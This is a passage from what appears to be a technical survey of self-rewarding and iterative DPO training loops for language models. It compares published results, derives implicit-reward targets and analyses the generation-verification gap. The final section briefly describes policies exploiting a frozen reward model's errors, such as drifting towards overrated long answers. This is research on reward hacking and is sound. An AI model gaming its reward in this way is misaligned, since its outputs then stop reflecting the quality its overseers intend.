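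In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the method with the much smaller Mistral-7B, and progress stalled. Length-controlled win rates over three rounds were 19.9%, 20.8% and 19.7%. The model gave about 80% of responses a score of 4 out of 5, so its scores hardly separated good responses from bad ones.

In their alternative, which needs no judge, they prompted the model for one answer worth 10 out of 10, which became the chosen response, and another worth only 3, which became the rejected one. In later rounds, they raised the score requested for the rejected response to make the pairs harder to tell apart. When they kept it at 3, the second and third rounds brought almost no improvement.

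The label depends only on which prompt produced the response, so this method has the same weakness as a fixed pairing of two generators. Some chosen responses contained phrases describing them as 10-point answers, which Xu and colleagues had to filter out. The prompt itself also accounts for part of the gain. Asking the starting model for a 10-point answer at test time, with no further training, raised its win rate from 21.5% to 22.5%, about half the gain from the first round.

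Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, introduced DICE, which uses the implicit reward to judge responses. They started from two models already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, sampled 16 responses per prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. The model trained in each round became the reference model for the next. The table compares the loops by length-controlled win rate.

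| Labels for new pairs | Starting model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested quality (Xu and colleagues) | Mistral-7B after preference training | 21.5% | 23.4% | 24.2% | 25.9% |
| Implicit reward (DICE) | Zephyr-7B | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | – |
| Written self-judgement (Chen and colleagues) | Zephyr-7B | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | – |
| Implicit reward (DICE) | Llama-3-8B after DPO | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | – |
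| Written self-judgement (Chen and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B after DPO | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | – |

Chen and colleagues report that results did not keep improving beyond three rounds. They also warn that a poorly trained implicit reward can make the whole process collapse.

In the ideal case, this loop adds no information about quality. Let $\pi_0$ be the model after its original DPO training. Using its implicit reward, with $\pi_0$ as the new reference model, gives the target

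$$\pi_1(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{2}$$

This repeats the change made by the original training, so halving $\beta$ in that training would have the same target. Any further benefit must come from how the implicit reward generalises to new responses, or from something added to the loop.

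DICE adds a penalty for each character, so that chosen and rejected responses have about the same average length, and mixes in some of the original UltraFeedback pairs. With neither addition, Zephyr reached only 13.3% in the first round, a gain of 0.6 points, and the loop did about as poorly as the one Lin and colleagues ran with implicit labels. The length penalty alone gave 18.9%, the original pairs alone 15.9%, and both together 19.0%. Most of the gain therefore depended on a human decision that longer answers should not be preferred just because they are long.

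Still, Chen and colleagues found the implicit reward fairly accurate on Zephyr's own responses. It agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for an outside reward model trained on 555,000 comparisons. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points. The implicit reward may be more accurate on a model's own responses than on those of other models. But when Lin and colleagues also had the model label its own samples, the explicit reward model worked better.

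### When chosen and rejected responses grow alike

As a model improves, its worst response to a prompt usually improves too. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this in Llama-3.1-8B over four rounds of self-rewarding. The gap between chosen and rejected responses, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the hidden representations of the two sets of responses became more similar.

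They argue that this removes the training signal. They prove that the part of the DPO gradient that sets the direction of the update has a length of at most

$$C\,\lVert h_c - h_r \rVert$$

where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the representations of the chosen and rejected responses and $C$ depends on the pair. As the representations converge, the update shrinks towards zero. But the measured responses were still some distance apart, and the model kept improving. Its length-controlled win rate started at 8.7% and reached 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9% over the four rounds. The gains became smaller and less regular, but training did not collapse.

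One remedy uses the starting model's worst response as the rejected one whenever it scores below the current model's worst. Over four rounds, this raised the final win rate from 19.9% to 25.7%. The full method also trains a temporary model in each round and uses its best response as the chosen one if it scores higher than the current model's best. With two rounds, which need about as much computation as four ordinary ones, the full method reached 27.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using older rejected responses.

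The benefit varied with model size. The full method raised Llama-3.1-70B's final win rate from 35.6% to 38.7%, but Llama-3.2-3B stayed at 3.4% with either method. When the rejected responses come from an older model, knowing which model wrote a response helps predict its label, so the policy could learn to avoid the older model's habits as well as its mistakes.

Xu and colleagues instead narrowed the gap deliberately, and their results improved too. Their chosen and rejected responses still came from prompts that asked for different quality, whereas a self-rewarding model has to find a difference between similar samples. A narrow gap may do harm mainly because it makes the labels unreliable. Relabelling the later pairs with a strong outside judge would help separate this effect from that of a smaller gradient.

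### Judging and writing

The main argument against self-labelling is that a loop can improve a model only where it judges better than it writes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, make this precise with the generation-verification gap. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the responses from model $f$, and $J(f_w)$ their average quality after the model has filtered or reweighted them by its own scores. The gap is

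$$\mathrm{gap}(f) = J(f_w) - J(f)$$

If training reproduces the filtered responses with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the new model improves by at least $\mathrm{gap}(f) - \varepsilon$. The table shows how the gap depends on the judge in an invented example where each answer is either right or wrong.

| Correct before filtering | Judge accepts correct answers | Judge accepts wrong answers | Correct after filtering | Gap, in points |
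|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 50% | 51.6% | +11.6 |
| 40% | 60% | 60% | 40.0% | 0 |
| 40% | 50% | 80% | 29.4% | −10.6 |
| 90% | 80% | 50% | 93.5% | +3.5 |

In the last row, the model writes correct answers 90% of the time but judges only 77% of them correctly, and filtering still helps. The judge only has to accept correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, so "judges better than it writes" is loose wording. The same judge helps less as the model improves, which would slow a training loop even if its gradients stayed large.

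Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers to each question. On two mathematics benchmarks, almost no method of judging gave small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B a positive gap. Medium-sized and large models always had one if they wrote out their reasoning before scoring. Relative to the remaining room for improvement, the gap grew with pre-training compute. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and this trend suggests that current models would judge their own answers better.

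Repeating the process still closed the gap within a few rounds, at a rate that didn't depend on the model's ability, and the responses became less varied. Most models gained nothing on factual retrieval or on reasoning tasks beyond their abilities. A stronger judge widened the gap. In Wang and colleagues' self-rewarding experiments, an outside judge with 13 billion parameters gave clearly better results than having the model judge its own responses. A 6-billion-parameter judge did about as well as the model itself.

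One reply to the limiting argument is that the inequality guarantees a minimum improvement but sets no maximum. A model that learns from easy problems may also get better at harder ones, although Song and colleagues saw no such effect. Their main experiments also filtered responses, whereas DPO on pairs can move a model beyond the responses in its data, as the test with bold headings showed.

Judging a response can also be much easier than writing one. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on pairs of routes through a network of points, where the chosen route visited every point once and returned to the start. Such a route is hard to find but easy to check. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, although the model never generated a correct route. A policy can score every correct response above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ without raising the total probability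 of correct responses by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, that factor is $e$, or about 2.7, so a total probability that starts at one in a billion could stay below three in a billion.

This result counts against one explanation of the implicit reward's poor generalisation, that it has to learn both to judge responses and to write them. It doesn't rule out a similar explanation of the trained models' performance. Razin and colleagues cite an argument by Swamy and colleagues that DPO usually does worse than RLHF because judging is easier than writing in many practical tasks.

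A loop can even work without a separate judging skill. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which the reward is the response's log-probability under the current model. With that model as the reference, the ideal next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

This makes likely responses more likely. At $\beta = 1$, if the correct answer has a probability of 60% and a single wrong answer has 40%, one round changes them to 69% and 31%. If the correct answer starts at 40%, it falls to 31%. Training this way makes a model more consistent, which helps on questions where its most likely answer is right. Each further round leaves less variety in the responses used to build pairs.

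All of these loops started with outside labels. Yuan and colleagues used human rankings, while Chen and colleagues and Xu and colleagues improved models already trained on UltraFeedback. The experiments therefore show how far a model can extend existing labels, but not what it could do without any.

### When the reward model is wrong

A separate reward model can also mislead the policy. In tests by Lin and colleagues, explicit reward models ranked about a third of pairs from unfamiliar datasets opposite to the recorded preference. Some of those preferences are doubtful, but a dataset builder who relied on such a model to label pairs would still add many wrong labels to the training data.

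Picking extreme scores makes the effect of a reward model's errors worse. Suppose the errors are independent of quality but vary just as much, and both follow normal distributions. The highest-scoring of 20 responses is then on average 1.32 standard deviations better than the mean, compared with 1.87 if the scores were perfect. Its score is also too high by an average of 1.32 standard deviations. With 200 responses, both figures rise to 1.94, so picking from a larger pool increases the error as much as the quality.

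Random errors largely cancel over many prompts because nothing in the responses predicts them, but shared errors remain. If a reward model overrates long answers, most pairs will push the policy towards longer answers, as happened in the online runs of Lanchantin and colleagues.

Repeated rounds with the same frozen reward model make the reward model easier to exploit, because the policy can move towards responses it overrates and then sample more of them. A fixed dataset limits this because the models that generated its responses have not adapted to the reward model, but it doesn't remove errors in the labels. *Direct Preference Optimization* also suggests that a slight fall in performance in one experiment may have come from DPO over-optimising its implicit reward.

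An answer checker is harder to fool, but it checks only the final answer and may accept a solution with faulty reasoning. Alongside their answer checker, Xiong and colleagues used a reward model that scores each step, and they took the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. Even with reliable labels, progress can be slow. Three rounds of ordinary sampling and DPO raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's average over seven mathematics benchmarks from 21.7% to 22.5%. Favouring problems of intermediate difficulty, as in their experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, raised it to 24.7% with the same sampling budget.
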